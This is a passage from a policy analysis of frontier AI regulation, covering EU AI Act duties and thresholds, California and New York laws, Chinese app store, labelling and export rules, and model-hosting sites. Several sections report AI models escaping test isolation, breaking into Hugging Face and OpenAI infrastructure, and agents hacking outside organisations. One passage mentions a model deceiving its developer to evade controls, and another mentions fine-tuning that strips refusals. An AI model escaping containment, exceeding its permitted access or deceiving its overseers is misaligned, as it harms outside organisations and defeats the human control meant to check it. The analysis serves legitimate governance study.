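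Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only threshold and may work best as an easy first filter for picking out companies that deserve a closer look. Its great advantage is that Alder can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results require a finished model and user numbers require a released one. A rule about how to train a model safely needs a trigger that the developer can check before training. The EU's threshold is close to a first filter, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the line. But the power to add models only helps if somebody notices a small, dangerous model in time.

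### What a provider has to do

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models of every size. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Because these are mainly disclosure duties, a developer could meet them all with a dangerous model.

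Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, contains the duties that deal directly with danger. Alder must evaluate its model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. Under the guidelines, it is a serious incident if a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.

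The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers may sign or ignore. A company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and can expect more questions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the chapter on safety and security, which is for developers of models with systemic risk. If Alder signs, it works through roughly the following steps:

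1. It writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks, and confirms it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch.
2. It identifies the systemic risks and works out scenarios for each. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
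4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. At least one tier must be beyond anything its models have yet reached.
5. If the risk is acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.
6. It sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model before release.

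After launch, Alder must also give independent evaluators free access to the most advanced version of its model, including variants with few safety restrictions, unless it offers an equally safe model. It must report serious incidents quickly, sometimes within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

The Code lists fewer risks than the 31 in China's national standard, and they are very different. A model could fail the Chinese tests for being rude about national heroes, which would raise no problem under the Code's safety chapter. The Chinese tests could also pass a model that answered every political question perfectly but could help someone make a pathogen, which would be a problem under that chapter.

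Developers of open-source models get a partial exemption. If the model has no systemic risk, the developer need not keep the technical documentation, supply information to firms that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. The developer must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal what the training data contained.

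To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The developer may still forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. Training Alder's model took more than 10²⁵ operations, so Alder has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not it publishes the weights.

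### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Cedar has changed Alder's model. The European Commission would treat Cedar as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change took more than one third of the computing that went into the original, a fraction its *General FAQ* still gave in April 2026.

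For Alder's model, one third is 10²⁵ operations. Cedar fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of school exercises, which by the same rule of thumb takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. The table compares Cedar with two more ambitious companies that start from the same weights.

| Modification of Alder's model | Extra tokens | Extra operations | Share of the original | New provider under the test? |
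|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's school exercises | 100 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% | No |
| A large collection of medical texts | 100 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 1% | No |
| Long further training in many languages | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

Because the number of parameters stays the same, the company meets the test if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as Alder did. For Cedar, that would take over 3.3 trillion tokens of school exercises. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

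Companies that neither know nor can estimate the original figure use a fallback limit of one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other models. Oddly, a company's duties can therefore depend on whether the original developer published its total. A company that trained Alder's model on a further 2 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10²⁴ operations, only a fifth of the original. It would be under the limit if Alder had published its total, but over the limit if Alder had kept the total secret and the company could not estimate it. In the second case, it would take on the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notification.

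A bigger problem is that the test measures the computing used to modify a model rather than the effect of the modification. Removing Alder's trained refusals may take even less computing than Cedar used to improve the model's Portuguese, yet the result could be far more dangerous. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission has made this harder to argue by telling companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they pass one third.

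It is also unclear who is responsible for a change that falls below the line. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this, though they seem to leave responsibility with the original provider. Alder might then have to answer for what Cedar did to its model, even though nobody told Alder about it. This arrangement protects small companies from paperwork, as the Commission intended, but it assigns the duty to a firm that cannot carry it out.

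### Where the model ends and the system begins

Regulating models requires a legal definition of a model, and critics doubt that the law can provide one. Sun and colleagues collected definitions from academic papers, laws and standards and found 83 for AI systems but only 43 for AI models. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as part of a system. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model.

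The uncertainty has practical effects. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may have remained in the model. The facial recognition company Clearview AI used the distinction in its defence, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces.

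For Alder's own products, the Commission avoids most of the difficulty by defining "model" broadly. The model starts with the main training run and includes everything Alder later does to it, before or after launch. If Alder builds the model into its own chatbot, the rules for models still apply alongside those for systems, and the AI Office supervises both. Alder therefore gains little by claiming that a fault was in the chatbot and not in the model.

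The objection is stronger when two companies are involved. Birch might give Alder's model a memory, a web browser and permission to send emails, making it more capable than it was in Alder's tests. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise only when agents are used in real settings. Alder can test its model with typical tools attached, as a careful developer does, but it cannot test every product its customers might build. Regulating the developer therefore deals well with abilities that come from training, but less well with those that customers add when they build products.

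### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

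The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). National authorities will do much of the work to enforce these rules, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance. Models, by contrast, have one regulator, so the EU could begin regulating them without waiting for 27 governments.

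The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on models, and whistleblowers. In an official FAQ described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, however, the Office says it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and will use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough.

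In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the hosting site Hugging Face on their own, from outside their test environment, as 高 recounts. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents in September, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

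Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act reaches, and one open question is whether it covers a model that escapes from testing. If it does not, the Act would miss some of the incidents that make the best case for regulating developers.

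### California, New York and the federal government

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically for frontier developers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has a further tier for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

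Alder's current model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, is too small to be covered by the California law. Suppose its next model takes 2 × 10²⁶. Alder must then publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

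Alder has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with nobody hurt, would probably count only if it involved that kind of deception.

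New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to the California law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

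| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
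| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties in the two states are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would take in $1 million in under an hour. The laws depend much more on publicity and the embarrassment of publicly breaking a promise. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a voluntary approach to access before release, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. Such a preview of a hosted model can reveal problems while the developer can still close access, but the developer chooses when the preview ends.

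### Developers who judge their own safeguards

Under these laws, the developer sets the limit on acceptable risk and judges whether its own model is below it. Singhal considers this closer to security than to safety, because the safeguards keep the model within the company's limit, but nobody has established that society would accept the remaining risk. Singhal's example is Meta, whose framework promises to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", with Meta deciding what is acceptable.

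California's law is the most exposed to this criticism. If Alder's framework requires extra protection only for a model that can attack a power grid without any human help, Alder could release a model that does nearly all of the work but needs an expert for one step. It could do so without the extra protection and still be following its framework. A more cautious competitor that set a lower threshold and then failed to abide by it could face a penalty. The law thus gives companies some reason to promise less, although journalists, customers and rivals can at least read a vague or weak framework.

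The EU has a better answer on paper. The AI Office can run its own evaluation and order changes, so Alder's judgment is not final. But the Office may not be able to do this often, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *Regulating AI Agents* also criticizes the EU's reliance on self-regulation, arguing that providers' wide discretion and industry's part in writing the standards could weaken the rules.

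A law can regulate developers without letting them set the pass mark. China's national standard, for example, fixes the pass rates. But nobody has agreed on equivalent marks for frontier risks. Bommasani and colleagues say it is still unclear which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to base rules on, and suggest that testing by government institutes may help. Moving the duty to Birch would not solve this, because Birch would be judging its own safeguards while knowing less about the model than the developer does.

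### Duties triggered by the model or by the firm

A law that regulates developers still has to specify which developers it covers. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold for this, and existing rules use several of them.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue above $500 million, in California and New York | Before training | May miss a small firm with a powerful model |
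| The cost of the model | More than 10²⁵ operations, in the EU | Before training, as an estimate | A weak guide to danger |
| The model's abilities or risks | Its score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | 10,000 registered business users, one of the EU's criteria for designation | After release | Too late for any duty before release |

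They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can use revenue or staff numbers, while one worried about cyberattacks should look at how well models carry them out. They advise against using ordinary measures of company size to find risky developers, because these may miss a small firm like DeepSeek, which built a hugely influential model, and catch a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. California's legislature did use a revenue threshold, but combined it with a computing threshold, which excludes companies such as supermarkets and airlines.

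In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose using the characteristics of the firm as the main trigger for regulation. Their rules would apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for example more than $1 billion a year. This avoids part of the problem with ordinary measures of size, because a supermarket chain with huge revenue but a small AI team would not be covered.

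Regulating the firm has practical advantages. Some safety matters concern the whole company and change little from one model to the next, such as how well Alder guards its weights, how it uses its models internally and whether its engineers can safely report a concern. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks would not have to ask each time whether the rules apply. It also could not escape the rules by distilling a large model into a small one, because its spending would still count.

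DeepSeek illustrates the weakness of a spending threshold. A company with good ideas and a modest budget could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold, and this becomes easier as training gets cheaper. A legislature could address this by applying the rules to any developer that meets either a spending test or a test of its model's measured abilities. California's fullest duties instead apply only to developers that meet two tests at once. A company with revenue of $400 million and the most capable model in the world would have to publish a report on the model and disclose critical incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

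## The case for regulating the channels that distribute models and apps

Every threshold for developers works only if the authorities can find a developer to regulate. Suppose someone trains Alder's model to stop refusing harmful requests and uploads the modified weights to a model-hosting site under an invented username. Alder cannot recall the copy, nobody is yet running it as a service, and the uploader could be in any country. But the hosting site is run by a company that the authorities can identify and contact, and it can remove the file within minutes of learning what it is.

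Channels also give regulators leverage over known companies abroad. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's app was unlawfully sending German users' data to China. DeepSeek had no office in the EU and did not comply with her request to fix the problem or withdraw the app. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which required both companies to review her report. They can stop Germans from installing the app, even though a German authority cannot switch off servers in China.

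China also has few channels for distributing its many thousands of AI products. An iPhone owner on the mainland gets apps from a single store, and phone makers and Tencent run most of the Android stores. A regulator that instructs a dozen companies can therefore affect thousands of apps, sometimes quickly. In early August 2023, about two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed a batch of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store.

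Removing an app from a store only partly limits access to a service, though. It stops new installations, but the app stays on the phones of people who already have it, and any browser version remains available. If Apple removed Birch's app, Birch could keep serving its existing users until someone ordered Birch itself to stop.

### What Chinese app stores have to check

China's app stores have had duties concerning generated content since January 2023. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires a store to review a deep synthesis app before listing it, verify that it has completed its safety assessment and filing, and supervise it afterwards. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

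The store checks that the operator has been through the official procedure but does not repeat the assessment, much as an airline checks a passport without investigating citizenship. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that led the drafting of a national standard for app stores, similarly calls the stores "gatekeepers" for personal information in *The national standard "Mobile Application Distribution Platform Service and Management Specifications"*.

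Under Article 7 of the labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, a store must also find out from each app's operator whether the app generates content and, if so, check the operator's documents on labelling. Since July 2026 stores have also had to check the assessments of companion chatbots.

To carry out these duties, Apple has added a page where app makers declare features such as chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Makers of new apps must supply this information when they submit them, and makers of existing apps have until 31 January 2027. Apple may have asked for such documents case by case before, but the page appeared more than fourteen months after the labelling measures took effect.

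Birch would use this page to declare its chatbot, give its registration details and upload its safety assessment. Because it uses another company's technology, it might also have to attach its agreement with Alder. That agreement may be the most useful of these documents, since it records whose model the app uses, which Apple could not learn from the app itself.

Checking documents catches an operator that never filed, but not one that filed and later changed something. If Birch replaced Alder's model with an unfiled one on its servers, the app on the phone would look the same, and Apple would have no particular reason to ask for the documents again.

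### How China divides the work of labelling

The labelling measures deal with a problem that no single company can solve, because generated content usually leaves the service that made it. Suppose Birch's chatbot makes a picture of a flooded street, and a user posts the picture on a social network as news. Birch knows that the picture is artificial, but the social network, which did not make it, controls the post.

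Birch therefore has to attach two labels before the picture leaves its service. One is visible text, with letters at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, or 50 pixels on a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image. The other is in the metadata, the descriptive data stored in the image file, and gives Birch's name or code and a reference number for the picture. The national standard GB 45438-2025 sets the formats and is compulsory, unlike the safety standard for generative AI services.

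The social network then looks for evidence and chooses its notice to viewers accordingly, under Article 6:

- If the metadata identifies the picture as generated, the network tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata contains no label but the user declares the picture to be generated, the network says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the network detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it says that it suspects so.

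The weaker notices are necessary because hidden labels are easy to lose. For example, a screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata, so the network then has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detector.

| Party | Main duty under the labelling measures | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Generating service | Add visible and hidden labels | Its own knowledge that it made the content |
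| Social platform | Look for labels, notify viewers, let users declare generated content | Metadata, users' declarations and detection |
| App store | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents | The operator's papers |
| User | Declare generated content when posting it; leave labels intact | The user's own knowledge |

This scheme covers Alder only if Alder itself counts as a generating service. It also makes an exception for users with a good reason to want a picture without a visible label, such as a designer preparing an advertisement. Birch may leave that label off if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and if it keeps a record of the request for at least six months. The picture must still carry the hidden label.

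Labelling has become a main reason for tougher enforcement of China's AI rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In 2026 the authorities sanctioned several services over labelling, including ByteDance's video editor, Jianying, and its image and video generator, Jimeng. Starting with services that make content, rather than channels that distribute it, was sensible because if a generator leaves out the hidden label, the social network's best check fails for every picture it produces. The duties of the network and the store are mainly a second line of defence.

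### Model-hosting sites

A model-hosting site has a harder task than an app store, because a model has no single purpose. Alder's weights could be used to build a tutor, a companion or a tool for writing malware, and the file looks the same in each case. The malware scans and identity badges described earlier do not show how a model will be used, so a site has to rely largely on the uploader's description.

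This description is called a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, but the cards often gave a firm like Cedar little information about safety.

| What came with the model | Models, out of 500 | Share |
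|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields on safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

Even the 75% figure makes safety documentation look better than it is, because many safety sections only warn that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests behind the warning or the conditions in which the safeguards fail. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Coverage depended on the developer, and Meta and Google covered more safety topics than Alibaba did for Qwen.

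The use policies also have a legal weakness. Most of the 500 models come with permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use the model for any purpose, so a separate policy forbidding some purposes may conflict with the licence. Chae and colleagues propose licences that make the restrictions binding, and a standard safety card. On the card, a developer would disclose which models its own was derived from, how it trained the safeguards and how they performed in tests. A hosting site could require this card for every upload. The card would help Cedar choose a base model, but a malicious uploader would lie on it.

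Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site can be liable for illegal content its users upload only if it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. Governments may not require the site to monitor everything users upload, but it must let anyone report illegal content and must deal with the reports. Sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. The European Commission has placed Apple's App Store and Google Play in this group.

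These rules fit photographs and posts better than they fit models. A sexual image of a child is illegal wherever it appears, but the stripped copy of Alder's model may be lawful to possess even if some of its output would not be, so a report about the copy might fail. The Act's definition of illegal content also covers material that is unlawful "in relation to an activity", so a regulator could argue that it includes a model whose main use is a crime. That argument is easier to make about an image model tuned to generate nude images of one actress than about a general model with its refusals removed.

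Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that models are difficult to moderate because they can both contain content and be open-ended tools. They studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub (a code-hosting site) and Civitai (a site for image models), and found the companies developing four kinds of response: licences, limits on access and use, automated moderation, and policies written in public. They consider all four useful but limited, and suggest that regulators could work through these sites in a careful and proportionate way.

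Sites that host models have largely had to decide for themselves what to restrict. In June 2022, for example, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. It acted on its own judgment about harm, and another site could reasonably have kept the model available to researchers who study hate speech.

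China's app store rules do not clearly solve this problem either. They cover platforms that distribute apps, but ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, distributes model weights. Someone who downloads weights from it does not receive an app with a filing number to check.

### Agents built into phones

A phone sold with an AI agent already installed is also a distribution channel. The buyer doesn't get the agent from an app store, so an app store may never check it. China regulates this channel through an existing telecoms requirement that phones have a network access licence.

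On 6 November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice applying the network access procedure to phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents (Xinhua, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026). *智能体终端准入新规落地* (李雁争, 2026) describes this as the first time such devices have come systematically under the network access rules, and says the reason is that agents, which now carry out tasks as well as talk, are unreliable.

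The manufacturer has most of the duties. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) lists several that it must meet before the licence is granted: checking that the agent works properly with the device, assessing the risk of fraud, and testing the agent's defences against it. Each agent should have a unique identity code so that apps and other agents can identify it. The phones on sale must match the one that passed, and a major change requires a report to the ministry and further tests.

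This last duty addresses a weakness of app stores, which usually examine a product when it arrives and may miss later changes. The notice also covers smaller upgrades. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要"持证上岗"了* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must submit a plan for upgrading an agent over the air, followed later by a report, and may formally offer the upgrade to users only after experts have assessed it. Repairs count as upgrades too, so this process could delay a fix that users want the same day, such as one for an agent that can be tricked into sending money to a stranger.

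It is also unclear how far the review extends beyond the phone. Much of an agent's ability may come from a model on the manufacturer's servers, which the manufacturer may be able to replace without sending anything to the device. The notice applies to upgrades by over-the-air delivery "and other means", which might include server-side changes, but a manufacturer could dispute that reading.

The ministry was already licensing these phones before it published the notice. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) reports that the first, a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, received approval in late August, and that three Honor phones and one from STEPX followed on 29 September. A regulator can thoroughly examine each of so few products, which would be impossible for a hosting site's daily uploads.

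### Controls at the border

Governments can also control a model when it crosses a border. The legal duty then falls on the exporter, who is often the developer, but passing the model on triggers that duty.

China's commerce and science ministries proposed such controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. The draft was open for comment until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls would apply to transferring a listed model abroad or deploying it on servers there, but not to foreigners using the same model through an API, a website or an app.

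If Alder were a Chinese company with a listed model, it could sell API access to a bank in Brazil without an export licence, but it would need one to install the weights in the bank's data centre. This is a sensible place to draw the line for safety, because Alder keeps control of an API but not of weights it has handed over.

Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme form of transfer, yet the draft would grant open-source releases automatic licences. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, although people outside China had been using DeepSeek's models for years.

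These controls cover a developer that uploads its weights and offers no public service, which the Interim Measures may miss. But an automatic licence is more like a notification than a test. The ministries learn that a model is leaving China, and perhaps have time to object, without learning whether it could help someone attack a power grid. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft similarly, as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow of models but is not doing so now.

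Hosted models may not stay exempt. Hogue-Spears reports in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including some not yet released.

The United States had already tried a control on hosted models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawyers soon debated whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

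The controls lasted 18 days. Mythos returned first, to approved American organisations, and Fable became available globally on 1 July. Hogue-Spears points out that work stopped overnight at companies that relied on the models. The episode shows how fast a government can act through a channel. It also shows how crude the result is when the channel lacks the information the rule depends on, since a rule about nationality became a ban on everyone, including Americans.

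The order could work only because Anthropic ran the models itself. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, foreigners would have had three days to download them, and the order would not have affected their copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right points.

American officials face a similar problem with Chinese open-weight models, which are already on American computers. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using the models, and warns that removing them later would take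 years.

A procurement rule like this regulates the buyer and leaves the download legal. The government can enforce it through contracts, without finding every copy. But a contractor would need to know which models are in the software it buys and how they were developed, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which earlier models shaped theirs. A contractor might honestly certify that it uses an American model without knowing that the model's maker had trained it on the output of a Chinese one. The government would also have to decide whether the rule covers such a model.

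### Whether channels can judge what they distribute

Critics object that a store or hosting site cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialists, secure facilities and a lot of time, and a hosting site would have to repeat the tests for each new derivative. A site that was legally liable for misjudging a model might stop accepting models from anyone it did not know.

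This is a good reason not to make channels examine models themselves. They can still check whether someone else has, as Chinese app stores do when they look for a filing number. This check is easy, and the number is hard to fake if the regulator publishes a list. But the check is only as good as the examination behind it. China's national standard does not test for dangerous abilities, so a valid filing number doesn't show whether a model has them.

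In Europe and California, a hosting site could ask a large developer for proof that it had published the documents the law requires, but there is no official list of models that have passed a capability test. The developer's duties also depend on training compute, and most uploads used far too little to be covered. The stripped copy of Alder's model would be a particular problem because its maker used very little computing, and Alder's safety report for the original would describe refusals that the copy no longer has.

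Agents make a decision at the point of listing even less reliable. 邬贺铨 (Wu Hequan), of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, spoke at a conference in Wuzhen two days before the ministry published its notice. He argued that apps had been fairly easy to regulate because the authorities could decide whether a store might list them. According to People's Daily Online, he thinks agents are different because they learn, change and call on other agents, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. A channel would have to monitor what an agent does after installation, which would make the channel's job more like a service provider's.

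### Copies that survive removal

A model removed from one site can remain available on others. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from its card payment processors. Two months later, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. *Monet*, the study of image models described earlier, also found banned models still available on an archive.

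Sites could share lists of what they have removed. The simplest way is to list each file's hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a site could block exact copies automatically. But if an uploader changes just one of the model's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the hash will be completely different and the model will behave almost exactly as before. To catch altered copies, a site has to compare the weights themselves, which takes more computing and becomes less certain the more the uploader has changed.

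How well removal works depends on who wants the model. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate will probably use whatever a search engine finds first, and if the popular sites have removed such models, some boys will give up. A state-backed hacking group will find a mirror, or will have saved the weights on the day Alder published them. Removal is therefore much more useful against common abuses by casual users than against frontier risks, where one determined group with a copy may be enough to cause the harm.

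Timing also matters. A hosting site can prevent the first download of a new frontier model by holding it for a few days while the developer proves it has met its legal duties. Once someone has downloaded the model, the site can only slow its spread. It would have little reason to delay a small model that classifies photographs of birds.

### Power over speech and competition

The main advantage of this approach is that there are few channels to regulate, but this is also its main danger, because it gives each channel more power. A store that may be punished for listing a bad app but loses almost nothing by rejecting a good one will tend to reject doubtful cases. If the store rejects Birch's app, Birch can appeal, but it cannot easily find another way onto an iPhone.

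In China, this power extends to political speech. The filing that a store verifies depends on tests that include "socialist core values", so the store helps enforce those rules without reading any conversations. Apple, an American company, does this in its mainland store. Civitai's ban shows that private companies can have a similar influence elsewhere. Payment companies forced the ban, and although few people will miss the models it removed, these companies could apply the same pressure to lawful models that they merely found embarrassing.

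The effect on competition is already visible in phones. Under the ministry's notice, app stores are to have developers declare by electronic signature whether agents may operate their apps, and an agent may not operate an app without its developer's consent. This protects people from an assistant that opens their banking app uninvited, but it also lets a company with a popular app block a rival's assistant. ByteDance's first agent phone operated other companies' apps without asking. Its second asks for permission, but the apps still block it, according to Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*.

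The EU's Digital Services Act offers some protection against arbitrary removal. A hosting site must give an uploader reasons for removing something, and all but the smallest platforms must also provide a way to complain. A legislature that gave channels new safety duties could also require them to answer complaints by a deadline and publish their grounds for refusal. These rights would help a developer whose model a site had removed by mistake, but they would do little for the maker of an assistant that a rival refuses to admit to its app, because nothing has been removed.

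## The case for dividing duties along the chain

When an app store lists Birch's chatbot, it relies on documents that Birch wrote, and Birch needed a statement from Alder to write some of them. Because companies depend on each other in this way, supporters of dividing the duties argue that if the law makes one company answer for the whole chain, that company will always have some duties it cannot carry out. They would give each company the duties it has the knowledge and power to carry out, and require the companies to tell each other what they know.

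In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) recommends allocating responsibility according to how much control each party has. It follows the example of cloud computing, where the cloud company secures the data centre and the customer decides who gets a password. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, app companies, users and "inference providers" (firms that host and run models) to secure the systems they control.

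Sharing the burden need not make the developer's part any smaller, though developers have an obvious interest in sharing it. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates this. OpenAI was testing its models with reduced safeguards, to measure their full ability to carry out cyberattacks, when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Under OpenAI's formula, Hugging Face would have to secure its own site, but OpenAI alone would have to contain the models, because only OpenAI could have done so.

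### A test for placing each duty

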